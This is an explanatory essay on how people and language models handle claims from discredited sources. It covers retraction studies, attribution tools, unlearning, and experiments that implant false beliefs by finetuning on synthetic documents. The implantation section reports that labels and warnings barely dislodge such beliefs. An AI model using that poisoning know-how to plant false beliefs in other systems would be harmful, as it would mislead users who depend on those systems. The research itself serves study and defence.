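These theories mostly treat a belief as either held or dropped, but discrediting a source often removes only part of the support for a claim. Probabilities can express how much support is lost. The figures below are illustrative.

Suppose the doctor starts out giving the compound odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent. She reads a report from a source, S, that would be eight times as likely to appear if the compound worked as if it didn't. Statisticians call this number a likelihood ratio. An independent report has a likelihood ratio of 3. By Bayes' rule, she multiplies:

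odds with both reports = 1/4 × 8 × 3 = 6, a probability of 6/7, or about 0.86

Then she learns that S would have published the same report whether or not the compound worked. Its likelihood ratio was really 1, so she should take the 8 back out:

odds without S = 1/4 × 3 = 3/4, a probability of 3/7, or about 0.43

She has gone from fairly confident to slightly doubtful. She can do this calculation only if she remembers that S supplied the factor of 8. If she has kept only the final 0.86, she can't tell which factors went into it.

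A rebutting defeater would be much easier to use, because she wouldn't need to know where her present odds of 6 came from. Suppose a new trial's result is eight times as likely if the compound doesn't work as if it does. She multiplies 6 by 1/8 and gets 3/4, the same answer as before.

When S is discredited, the doctor may still be able to estimate how many of her beliefs it affects. Say she has 1,000 beliefs about drugs, each supported by two reports of the same strengths as in the example, and she reckons that 5 per cent of them rested on S. She can't tell which. For any one of them, the best she can do is take the average:

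0.95 × 0.857 + 0.05 × 0.429 = 0.836, or about 0.84

This is the correct response to what she knows. About 836 of the 1,000 beliefs should turn out to be true, where she would previously have expected 857. But 0.84 is the wrong figure for each individual belief. The 50 that rested on S should fall to 0.43, so she remains far too confident of them. The other 950 should have stayed at 0.86, but she has lowered them by two percentage points.

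The small drop would probably not change what she does. If she acts only on beliefs with a probability of at least 0.7, she will keep acting on all 1,000. About 29 of the 50 she should have stopped acting on are false.

On average, Harman's advice does her little harm here, because leaving every belief at 0.86 is much closer to the correct 0.84 than giving them all up would be. The loss is still serious, though, because the errors fall on 50 particular beliefs and on the patients she treats by them. Harman would have doubted that people could do such sums across all their beliefs. He thought that belief is mostly yes or no, and that updating every probability would require far more numbers than a person can store.

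The calculation also assumes that the two reports were independent. If the other one was a review that merely repeated S, it added no evidence, and she should never have reached 0.86. S alone, with a ratio of 8, would have taken her odds to 2, a probability of 0.67, and without S she should return to 0.20. To know whether to go down to 0.43 or to 0.20, she also needs to know where the other report got its information.

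### Remembering the topic or the period

The doctor doesn't need to recover the exact source to do better than the average. It helps to know anything that makes S a more likely source for some of her beliefs than for others. If a share f of a group of beliefs rested on S, the right probability for each belief in the group is

0.857 − 0.429 × f

Suppose she finds out that S wrote only about kidney drugs, and 100 of her 1,000 beliefs are about those. All 50 of the affected beliefs must be among the 100, so f rises from 0.05 to 0.5. Suppose she also finds out that S was active for only three years, and she learned 60 of her beliefs about kidney drugs in that time, including the affected 50. The group shrinks again:

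| What she can recall | Beliefs under suspicion | Probability of each | Probability of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the source | 1,000 | 0.84 | – |
| The topic | 100 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| The topic and the period | 60 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| The source itself | 50 | 0.43 | 0.86 |

Knowing the topic is enough to restore 900 beliefs to their full probability. It also lowers the 100 suspect ones below the 0.7 that she requires before acting, so she will now stop and check them. Half of the 100 never depended on S, and she will hesitate over those unnecessarily. But she could finish checking 100 beliefs to find the 50 bad ones, whereas with no idea of the source she would have to check all 1,000.

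People often keep rough memories of this kind after forgetting the name of an article. The doctor may know that she already believed something at medical school, before S had published anything. That belief can't have started with S, although a report by S may later have made her surer of it. She may also remember picking up several ideas from one enthusiastic colleague who read S's work closely. In each case she is estimating f, and she can give different beliefs different values without determining where any of them came from.

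Her estimates can still be wrong. If she attributes a brochure's claim to a good journal, she will lower her confidence in the claim too little when the brochure turns out to be worthless.

Feldman's point about track records is also more useful here, because he relied on his memory being accurate about politicians, not about everything. The news about S weakens the doctor's record on kidney drugs but not her record on antibiotics, so she can tell that her general confidence in her memory is no longer enough when the question is about kidney drugs.

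Karen could use the same kind of clue. She may have forgotten why she thinks she was lazy in her music course, but remember that the idea first occurred to her in the week the report arrived. This wouldn't prove that the report gave her the idea, but it might make her fairly sure that it did, and then even on Harman's theory she should give up the belief.

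## What do language models do with claims whose source has been discredited?

The doctor never connected the retraction with her belief, because she had forgotten the article. A language model may have trained on both the article and the retraction notice, so in principle it could warn a user about the compound without a reminder. When researchers tested this with well-known retracted papers, the models usually gave no warning.

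### Retracted papers

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, collected 217 papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. Journals had later retracted most of them, and the rest had been corrected, given an official expression of concern or criticised elsewhere. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the title and abstract of each paper and asked it 30 times to grade the research on the four-star scale that the UK uses to assess its universities.

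None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or an ethical problem. Nearly three-quarters of the papers averaged at least three stars ("internationally excellent"). Another 27 scored below 2.5, but the model gave ordinary reasons, such as a small sample or a lack of new ideas. It might have marked some of them down because it had learned of their retractions, though nothing in the reports confirms this.

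Grading a paper is an indirect test, so the researchers also took 61 claims from retracted papers, such as "Green coffee extract reduces obesity", and asked the model ten times whether each was true. They left out papers that journals had retracted only for duplicate publication or ethical violations, since those findings might be sound.

| Answer about the claim | Share of 610 answers |
|---|---|
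| True or generally true | 43.8% |
| Consistent with research | 9.5% |
| Partly true, or true in some contexts | 13.0% |
| Controversial or uncertain | 11.0% |
| Not established, or not supported by research | 21.6% |
| False | 1.1% |

About two-thirds of the answers were therefore at least partly favourable. The model labelled 12 of the claims true all ten times. One of these claims, about the earliest known species of cheetah, rested on a single forged fossil. The journal had retracted the paper behind it in 2012, more than a decade before the test.

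A retracted claim may still be true, and other studies may support it, so agreeing with one isn't always a mistake. The claim about the cheetah is the only one that Thelwall and colleagues identify as clearly false, so these figures don't show how often the model was wrong. They do show that it rarely treated a claim as doubtful because of its source. Timing explains little of this, because only three of the 61 claims came from papers retracted after the model's training data ended in October 2023.

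The model doubted five claims every time, including three about COVID-19, on ivermectin, face masks and vaccination. OpenAI may have trained the model to be careful with these subjects, or the model may have learned from the many texts that dispute the claims directly. In the second case, it was responding to evidence against the claims, not to the retractions.

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested whether three open models that could not search the web would recognise retracted papers from their titles and abstracts. The 161 papers came from the same collection and had all been retracted before October 2023. OpenAI's GPT OSS recognised 18 per cent as retracted, Google's Gemma 3 16 per cent, and DeepSeek R1 12 per cent.

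The models rarely made the opposite mistake. When Thelwall gave them titles and abstracts of unretracted articles, they wrongly called an article retracted 28 times in almost 49,000 answers. All three also recognised the same 14 retracted papers, whereas independent guesses would have agreed on fewer than one. They must have learned something about those retractions in training.

The models' knowledge of retractions was often vague. Gemma correctly identified a retracted paper on superconductivity, but said the problem was fabricated data and results that nobody could reproduce. The journal's notice instead said that the paper misdescribed where its materials came from and how the team took the measurements and processed the data. When models gave details of a retraction, they often got the journal wrong and nearly always got the volume number wrong.

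Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots, including ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, a list of 132 papers and asked which had been retracted. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German anaesthetist with more retractions than anyone else in Retraction Watch's ranking. Another 50 were papers of his that journals had not retracted, and the rest were by other people named J. Boldt.

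On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18 per cent of Boldt's other papers, compared with about 4.5 per cent of papers by his namesakes. They seem to have relied partly on his reputation, which is a sensible reason to suspect a paper but doesn't show whether a journal has withdrawn it. Three months later, some chatbots had started to hedge, for example by calling a paper "worth double-checking".

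All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Current chatbots can search for retraction notices, and Thelwall limits his conclusions to models working offline. But searching helps only if the chatbot does it, and a user who asks whether the compound protects the kidneys hasn't asked it to check for retractions.

### Why a retracted claim can survive

A model that repeats a retracted claim may never have learned of the retraction, may have learned of it without linking it to the claim, or may have made the link and repeated the claim anyway. These failures look the same to a user but need different remedies.

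A language model can't learn during training about a retraction that a journal publishes afterward. It may also learn little from an earlier retraction, because models learn best from repetition, and hundreds of reviews may repeat a finding that only one short notice retracts.

The link between a claim and its source article may be harder for a model to learn than the article's retraction. To warn a user about the compound, a model has to get from the claim to the article and from the article to its retraction. Models are poor at naming the article behind a finding, so they may fail at the first step even if they would recognise the article's title as that of a retracted paper. Thelwall suggests that models may store information about retractions in a form they seldom retrieve when given a title and abstract. When the models he tested wrongly answered that a paper had not been retracted,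 they often gave the reason that the text supplied didn't mention a retraction, so they seem to have checked that text and not what they had learned.

Neither of Thelwall's studies can show how often a model makes the link and still repeats the claim. The 2025 study asked about claims without finding out whether the model knew of the retractions, and the 2026 study asked about retractions but not about claims. A test that combined the questions, each in a fresh conversation, could separate the failures:

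| Failure | Was the article retracted? | Is the claim true? | Is the claim true, with the notice in the context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned of the retraction | "No" | "Yes" | Expresses doubt |
| Learned of it but doesn't link it to the claim | "Yes" | "Yes" | Expresses doubt |
| Links it but keeps the claim | "Yes" | "Yes", perhaps mentioning the retraction | "Yes" |

A "no" to the question about the article would not prove ignorance, since the model might answer differently if the researcher reworded the question. The researcher also should not treat "false" as the right answer about the claim, because a good answer would mention the retraction and then weigh any other evidence.

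Two accidents suggest that models usually notice a retraction when the context mentions it. In the 2025 study, the researchers mistakenly submitted two papers with a retraction notice in place of the abstract. These averaged 1.01 and 1.13 stars, far below almost all the other papers. In the 2026 study, three articles in the comparison set had "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. When the models had the full text, eight of their nine answers correctly called these articles retracted. But noticing a label is easier than revising a claim, and in the 2025 study the model had no findings to rate highly because the notices had replaced the abstracts.

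### False claims from synthetic documents

Retracted papers make an untidy test because nobody knows what else a model read about the same claims. Slocum and colleagues had more control in their experiments on implanted beliefs, because they chose the false claims and produced the documents that supported them. They used 24 claims of four kinds:

| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
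| Earlier event, false but conceivable | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Conflict with basic knowledge | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |

For each claim, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. A language model turned this description into research papers, news stories, textbooks and other documents, then revised them. The researchers trained Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

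They then tried to discredit the documents in several ways. Making the people and institutions less credible had little effect. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief somewhat on certain tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so it is unclear which change weakened belief.

The researchers also warned the trained model before asking it a question. The warning began "You were just finetuned on something false" and told the model to answer from common sense and first principles. It lowered belief only slightly for most claims, but had more effect on some that conflicted with basic knowledge. When Llama had received a false claim only in its instructions, without being trained on it, it gave up the claim much more readily after the same warning.

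Although the warning didn't name the false claim, it came just before a question about that claim and asked the model to take special care with its answer. That should have greatly narrowed down which claims to suspect, so a small drop is harder to justify here than it was for the doctor, who couldn't tell which of her beliefs rested on a bad source.

The model could rarely have identified the false claim by itself. Slocum and colleagues asked trained models to identify the false information they had recently learned. Models trained only on the synthetic documents sometimes named the right subject, but they did so about as often when asked what *true* information they had learned. The subject came up readily, with no sign that the models regarded it as suspect. Models trained with the final version of the method, which added the web pages and a short tag at the top of each synthetic document,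 almost never named the right subject.

Longer reasoning did not help much either. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and asked it to think critically about how reliable its knowledge was. It changed its position during its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. In one example, it considered that recipes commonly recommend baking cakes at 350°F but still settled on the false 450°F. Slocum and colleagues suspect that current training gives models little practice in questioning what they have learned, so later models might do better.

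Slocum and colleagues put a line at the top of every synthetic training document stating that it was meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they also listed which parts were false. The labels weakened the model's belief in claims that conflicted with basic knowledge, but had little or no effect on its belief in more plausible ones. Yet when shown a labelled document and asked whether it was trustworthy, the model easily found the label and recognised that the document was false. Either the model did not use this ability in training, or using it did not prevent the model from coming to believe the claim.

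The experiment is like stamping "retracted" on every copy of an article before a model trains on it. If the article made a plausible claim about a kidney drug, the stamp might do very little to keep the model from learning the claim. But the experiment is an extreme case, because thousands of labeled documents repeated each claim. A model would probably learn much less from a single article, stamped or not.

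Training a model on a false statement does not always make the model believe it. In another version, Slocum and colleagues trained the model on conversations whose instructions said that certain claims were false but that the model must pretend they were true. When they later removed the instructions, the model no longer asserted the claims. They think the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. The same instruction did less to prevent false beliefs when it appeared at the top of a document instead of in a conversation.

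A model can also retain the name of a false source along with its claim. One set of documents described a discovery that traders unconsciously favour prices at certain mathematical ratios, and credited it to a fictional Dr Elena Marconi. When the researchers asked the trained model to improve a trading program, it used the false theory in its plan and cited Marconi's 2018 research. This model could at least connect a notice about Marconi's study to the theory, which would not be possible for an article whose name had left no trace.

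### Correcting the fact but not the decision

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained their models on a correction afterwards, which Slocum and colleagues did not do. They also tested whether a model's answer to a direct question predicts what happens when someone relies on the model for a decision.

Researchers trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements per country, and trained matching models on true ones. In a guessing game, a simple program then had to pick the capital from eight cities with a model's help. It asked the model seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" and chose the city that best fitted the answers. The questions overlapped enough for the program to correct any single wrong answer.

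When asked directly, the eight models ranked the false capital above the true one in 96 to 100 per cent of cases. But training on false capitals raised the share of games in which the program picked the false capital by only 2 to 14 percentage points. The models had learned to favour "Berlin" after "The capital of France is", but they did not consistently answer as if Berlin were the capital.

The false training also did damage that did not show in the answers to direct questions. In Google's Gemma 2, the share of games with the right capital fell from 88 to 62 per cent, but the false capital's share rose by only 10 percentage points. Some answers fitted Paris and others Berlin, and together they could lead the program to a third city. With half as many false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. But those 15 cases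 accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which its choice switched from the true capital to the false one.

When Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false facts and then on the true ones, the models answered correctly again, but their decisions did not fully recover. A test that only asked for the capital of France would have made the correction look successful.

Tian and Rizoiu found something similar with real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, 183 people in New South Wales faced legal action of various kinds, and police charged 24 over fires they were suspected of lighting deliberately. Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on the posts, on corrected versions of them or on neutral text, with three training runs for each. They then asked each trained model for summaries, opinions and public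 briefings about the fires.

The models trained on the false posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Most of the prompts had not mentioned arson, and some answers described the arrests without giving the inflated number. Models still made claims about arrests when the researchers changed the number in the posts to the correct 24 but kept the misleading wording, so correcting only the number would not have removed those claims.

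### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, planted a false claim online to show her students where chatbots get their information. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she describes inventing bixonimania, a condition that supposedly turns the eyelids pink after too much screen time. She mentioned it in a few blogs and posted papers about it on a preprint server, where researchers share work that no journal has reviewed.

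The papers contained clear signs that they were fake. Their lead author, whose name translates roughly as "the Lying Loser", worked at a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city. According to the methods section, the whole paper was made up, including its 50 patients. The acknowledgements included thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and the listed funders included the Sideshow Bob Foundation.

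Chatbots offered the diagnosis anyway. When Osmanovic Thunström described red eyelids, they first suggested conjunctivitis or an allergy, then bixonimania after she had ruled out more common causes and mentioned long hours at a screen. Microsoft's Copilot was discussing the condition by April 2024, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

Researchers in India made the same mistake, citing bixonimania as a real condition in a 2024 paper in *Cureus*. The journal retracted the paper in March 2026, ThePrint reports. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation made the disease look more real to chatbots. It gave the claim a second source, and a reader who saw only the *Cureus* paper would have missed the jokes.

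She expected the disease to reach chatbots through Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that developers use for training. But her test can't show whether a chatbot learned of the disease in training or found it through search. Copilot came with Microsoft's search engine and could have found the preprints when a user asked. In that case, the model may have had the warnings in its context and ignored them, or the search tool may have supplied only a title and a few sentences that didn't include the warnings. If a model learned of the disease in training, the case looks more like Slocum and colleagues' labelled documents.

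Bixonimania also had an advantage over most false medical claims, because it was new and no text contradicted it. Now it has a Wikipedia page, and many news stories connect its name with the hoax. Few retracted papers get such publicity, so newer models may recognize bixonimania as a hoax and still repeat the claim about the doctor's compound.

### Replaced statements in a conversation

When a false statement and its correction are both in a model's context, researchers don't need to find out what the model learned in training. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) studied a simple version of this by giving eight models conversations in which a user asks for something, such as a restaurant table at six o'clock, and later changes a detail, such as the time to eight o'clock.

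In this kind of model, later text can't change the numbers already computed for earlier text. The change to eight o'clock therefore doesn't overwrite the original request, and the model has to determine which one applies. Dokme and Heck found that a probe could still recover the old detail from the numbers computed where the user first mentioned it. The probe was 87 to 90 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing between the old and new details.

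To see whether the old detail still mattered, they blocked the model from using the words that contained it. They compared pairs of conversations that were identical until the end, where the user either kept the first detail or replaced it. They then measured how far the blocking lowered

log P(first detail) − log P(second detail)

The average drop was 14.7 when the first detail still applied and 6.3 when the user had replaced it. The models took account of the change, but the old words kept much of their influence. Some drop was to be expected in both cases, because blocking removed the only mention of the first detail.

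Actual mistakes give clearer evidence. Dokme and Heck collected cases in which a model used a detail that the user had replaced, then reran the model with the old words blocked. This corrected 17 of 28 mistakes (61 per cent) by a Qwen model and 47 of 121 (39 per cent) by a Llama model. Blocking random or unrelated words corrected only 7 to 11 per cent. The old statements therefore caused a substantial share of these errors.

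Larger models were better at choosing the current detail. In pairs of conversations that differed only in a final cue about which detail applied, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters got both versions right in 3 per cent of pairs, and a Llama model with 70 billion did so in 72 per cent. Changing a booking is also simpler than retracting an article, because the user plainly wants the new time, whereas a retraction leaves open whether the compound works.

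### How far this resembles continued influence in people

The continued influence effect, seen in the readers who still blamed paint and gas for the warehouse smoke, requires a person to have received a specific correction and, usually, to remember it. Most of the evidence about models doesn't meet that condition. GPT-4o-mini may never have learned of the retractions, and the warning that Slocum and colleagues used didn't identify what was false. A model that repeats a claim in these tests is more like the doctor who can't connect the notice with her belief than like a reader who accepts the correction but still uses the old information.

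Tian and Rizoiu's results come closer. After training on the true facts, their models gave the right capital when asked, just as readers can correctly report that the closet was empty, but the false fact still affected judgements that depended on it. The cause may differ, since people seem to hold on to false information because it explains something, and the false capitals explained nothing. The models may have learned the correction in a form that worked for direct questions but not for questions about groups of cities. The arson story is a better parallel because it explained the fires, but the researchers compared models trained on different posts and did not test whether another explanation would displace it.

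In Dokme and Heck's experiment, the user states the change outright, so it meets the requirement of a specific correction. The results also show something like the fading of a warning in the sleeper effect. Immediately after the change, all eight models depended more on the new words than on the old ones. Four turns later, four models showed no clear difference and the other four depended more on the old words. But by then a model may have repeated the new detail elsewhere in the conversation and be relying on that copy, which this measurement would not detect. The model also still has the exact words of the user's correction in its context, unlike a person who has forgotten a warning.

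## Can the source be recorded, traced or removed?

When a journal retracts the doctor's article, a company whose model trained on it must find out which claims the model learned from it and how much support they still have. This is easier if the company recorded where its data came from before training. *OriginBlame* (2026) describes software that does this for each part of a training dataset, much as programmers' tools show who wrote each line of a program. With such a record, the company could at least confirm that the article was in the dataset.

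But nobody can add the record to a dataset that already exists, and it covers only the step from raw text to finished dataset. It would not show that a review in the same dataset had taken its claim from the article, or what the model had learned from either.

### Teaching a model to cite its training text

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to record sources in the model itself. In source-aware training, developers attach an identifier to each document and then teach the model to cite it. The researchers tested this on 100,000 short documents they built from facts about invented people. Each document covered two to four people, and each fact appeared in only one document. The identifier combined the first three letters of each surname, so a document about people called Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston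 was labelled bro-goo-aus-joh.

They continued pretraining TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on the documents with the identifiers inserted. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the documents, with the right identifier after each answer. Finally, they asked it about the other half, whose identifiers it had seen in the documents but had never been trained to cite. The software allowed it to produce only identifiers that existed.

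The identifier's position made a large difference. When it appeared once, at the start or end of a document, the model cited poorly. Khalifa and colleagues think the model had linked the identifier to the whole document rather than to individual facts. When the identifier came after every sentence, the model named the right document for 47 per cent of the questions it answered correctly. The surnames in the questions gave it a hint, but they don't explain the result, because the model suggested quite different documents for two people with the same surname and still cited the right document 40 per cent of the time when the identifiers were random digits.

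Repeating the identifier lengthened the training text by about 80 per cent and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. Training also required several versions of each document, with the sentences in different orders. To limit the extra training, the researchers suggest labelling only sources that developers consider reliable, such as Wikipedia. That policy might have covered COOPERATE, which appeared in *The Lancet*, but it would leave out a drug company's brochure.

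Real documents are much harder for models to cite than these artificial ones. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and newly written documents, with titles as identifiers. When they put the title at the end of each stretch of text, 2.4 per cent of the citations that a Qwen model gave for scientific questions named the right paper. Repeating the title after each fact, which had worked on the invented biographies, raised this to just 2.5 per cent.

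To solve this, they trained the model on questions and answers that other models had written about the documents. Some questions were about the contents of a named document. Others required an answer that drew on several documents and cited each one. After this training, the model cited the right paper 32.6 per cent of the time. The extra text was about seven times as long as the original documents.

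More repetition could not replace this practice. Using the newly written documents, Huang and colleagues trained one model for longer on the same text and titles. It became much better at naming a document when given the full text (75 per cent, up from 27), but slightly worse when given only a question and its own answer (6 per cent, down from 8). A model that had practised citing scored 54 per cent in the second case. Memorising which title belongs to a text is evidently a different skill from recalling the title when stating a fact.

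If a model trained in this way named the article whenever it recommended the compound, software could check the citation against a list of retractions and warn the doctor. At present about two-thirds of the citations would name the wrong paper, so the software would miss many retractions. A citation might also name a document that supports the claim but contributed little to the model's learning of it. This could not happen with the invented biographies, where each fact had only one source, but the claim about the compound may appear in dozens of places in the training data of the doctor's model.

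Labelling whole datasets is easier than labelling documents. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DebugLM*, trained two models with 8 billion weights each on five datasets, each with its own tag. When a developer adds a special marker to a question, the model gives the tag of the dataset behind its answer, and the tag was right about 96 per cent of the time. A small separate classifier did slightly better, so the datasets must have been fairly easy to tell apart by subject and style. The built-in tags had an advantage over most outside methods when the answer was a single letter, which gave those methods too little text to work with.

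A developer can also block a dataset without further training by putting its tag in front of a question. In the test, the models then refused nearly all questions that drew on the blocked dataset and almost none of the others. This would be a fast response to a discredited source, but the doctor would get a refusal instead of an answer that weighed the remaining evidence. The datasets covered different subjects, so the test can't show what happens when a good source and a bad one make the same claim.

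Developers would need a tag for every article to be able to block a single one. Mo and colleagues successfully used 199 tags for individual authors, but they don't know whether the method would work with millions of overlapping sources. Developers also have to add the tags during training, so the method won't work on a model that is already trained.

### Tracing an answer to its documents

Training-data attribution estimates, from outside the model, which training documents contributed to an output. The usual starting point is to ask what would have happened without a document:

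influence = P(answer, trained on everything) − P(answer, trained without the document)

Suppose the model gives the claim about the compound a probability of 0.60, and an identical model trained without the doctor's article gives it 0.58. The article's influence is then only 0.02, but the claim may still have no other good support. If 50 reviews had copied the claim from the article, the second model would still have learned it from them. To measure the article's full effect, developers would have to leave out the reviews as well, so they would need to know which texts copied from which.

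Retraining a large model once for every document would take too much computation. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that takes less. Researchers pick a stretch of training in which a model learned a fact, edit the documents that they think taught it, and repeat only that stretch. For example, if they think a model learned the capital of France from documents that mention both France and Paris, they can remove one of the names and check whether the model still learns the fact. In these experiments, the available methods for finding relevant documents did not fully explain which questions a model could answer. The test requires a saved copy of the model from just before that stretch and the exact order of the training text.

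Most methods estimate influence from gradients instead, by measuring how closely a document's gradient aligns with an answer's, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues did with their made-up source tags. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) applied a refined version called TrackStar to a model with 8 billion weights and all 365 million passages of its training text. TrackStar corrects for weights whose gradients are usually large and for patterns common to all questions of the same type. It then compresses each gradient to about 65,000 numbers, but the compressed gradients still took up 87 terabytes.

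The researchers tested TrackStar on 5,415 simple facts, such as which country a college is in, and compared it with two ordinary search methods: BM25, which matches words, and Gecko, which matches texts by their overall meaning. They checked how often each method found a passage that stated the fact. To measure a passage's influence, they trained the finished model on it for one more step and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose.

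| Method | Found a passage stating the fact in its top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

The documents that most influence a model's answer are therefore often not the ones that state the fact. For example, the model correctly completed a sentence about where Alemayehu Shumye died, giving "Addis Ababa". The passage that TrackStar ranked highest was about another Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have predicted the city from Shumye's name alone, without any stored information about him.

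Some of the gap comes from TrackStar, which occasionally ranks irrelevant passages highly. It also uses gradients from the end of training, when the model may be so confident of a common fact that even the texts that taught it that fact produce small gradients. The passages TrackStar chose were more likely to state the fact when the model was larger or further along in training, so the gap may be narrower in today's models.

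To judge how much evidence is left for the compound, the company should look for documents that report on it, and an ordinary search is a better way to find them than tracing which texts influenced the model's answer. Tracing influence matters if the company wants to change that answer, because removing the article may have little effect if other texts are responsible for it.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a much faster tool that looks only for exact matches. It takes a response from one of the OLMo models, finds phrases that also occur in the training text, and shows the documents that contain them. The tool searches a sorted index of the 3.2 billion training documents, so it can process a typical response in about 4.5 seconds. A user can often open the original web page and judge whether to trust it.

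The tool would help the doctor if the model had copied a distinctive sentence from the article. For a common phrase, such as "protects the kidneys", it picks ten matching passages at random, so it could easily miss the article. A match could also come from a text that disputes the claim. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the response or as evidence for it.

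Exact matching also fails when a model rewords its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival method on snippets longer than 15 tokens, because each new name broke up the match. A medical claim is at least as easy to reword. A company can use any of these tools only if it has kept the training text, and outsiders can use them only if the company has published it.

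Attribution scores for single documents may be too unreliable to act on. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026, accepted at the language model conference COLM) used TrackStar to score 5.68 million documents from the training text of OLMo 3. The researchers found the individual scores too noisy to interpret, so they sorted the documents into 576 groups by topic and format, such as customer support pages about literature, and averaged the scores in each group.

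They then checked the averages by making the model unlearn the groups that seemed most important for a task. If the scores were right, this should do more damage than unlearning random groups on the same topics. It did for a test of social reasoning, where accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points more. For science reasoning, unlearning the random groups did slightly more damage, and for two tests of knowledge the differences were close to zero.

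The project used about 37,000 hours of computing on advanced AI chips. It gives some evidence that attribution can identify the broad kinds of text behind an ability. The method might show that a model's medical answers depend on question-and-answer pages, but it could not identify one retracted trial.

### Removing a claim from the weights

Even if the company knows which claims it wants to withdraw, retraining the model without the article would be extremely expensive. Unlearning instead changes the finished weights so that the model behaves as if it had not learned some material. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested unlearning with SciUnlearn, a benchmark of scientific claims that includes 141 from 91 retracted papers.

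The papers came from Dolma, an open collection of text used to train OLMo models. The researchers had GPT-5 extract the claims and write several questions about each, in formats such as multiple choice and true or false. They divided the questions into two sets that covered the same claims in different ways. For the doctor's claim, one set might include a question about whether the compound protects the kidneys, and the other a question about which organ it protects. A model that has unlearned the claim itself should do badly on both sets, even if the researchers used only one for unlearning.

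One of the methods, gradient difference, runs part of the training procedure in reverse. Leaving out the factors that balance its two parts, the rule is

new weights = old weights − η × gradient(answers to keep) + η × gradient(answers to forget)

The minus sign makes the answers to keep more probable, as in ordinary training, while the plus sign makes the answers to forget less probable. Another method, negative preference optimisation, trains the model to treat the old answers as answers to avoid, and the version below also trains it on answers to keep. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected ones.

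| Model and method | Set 1 | Set 2 | Claims from papers that the retracted papers cited | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, before unlearning | 88 | 85 | 87 | 59 |
| OLMo 3, gradient difference on set 1 | 45 | 78 | 86 | 59 |
| OLMo 3, gradient difference on set 2 | 55 | 44 | 68 | 56 |
| Llama 3, before unlearning | 85 | 76 | 84 | 65 |
| Llama 3, negative preference on set 1 | 33 | 13 | 66 | 51 |
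| Llama 3, negative preference on set 2 | 44 | 2 | 81 | 56 |

When the researchers used gradient difference on set 1, OLMo's score on those questions fell by nearly half, but its score on other questions about the same claims fell by only about 7 percentage points. The model had mostly just stopped giving particular answers to the set 1 questions. Using set 2 had a wider effect, lowering the score on set 1 from 88 to 55 per cent. But the model also lost many claims that the researchers wanted it to keep, from papers that the retracted papers had cited.

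Negative preference optimisation made Llama forget more widely but also reduced its general knowledge. After unlearning on set 1, Llama answered only 13 per cent of set 2 correctly, and its score on the general test fell from 65 to 51 per cent. The researchers conclude that current methods tend to suppress particular wordings more than the claims behind them.

Llama's lowest scores seem too low for ignorance alone to explain. Most of the questions offer a choice of answers, so a model that had never been trained on the claims should get a fair number right by guessing. A score of 2 per cent suggests that the model had learned to avoid the right answers, or that its responses no longer fitted the expected form. It is also unclear what Llama had originally learned from the papers, because Meta has not published its training text. Llama may have got some questions right by choosing the most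 plausible option.

Paul and colleagues tested models with 7 or 8 billion weights and did not try methods that target a model's internal numbers directly. Larger models or newer methods might do better. With better records, developers would also know which texts to target. *OriginBlame* tests this on only one model and three authors, in a single run, and the records helped on only one of two measures of what the model retained.

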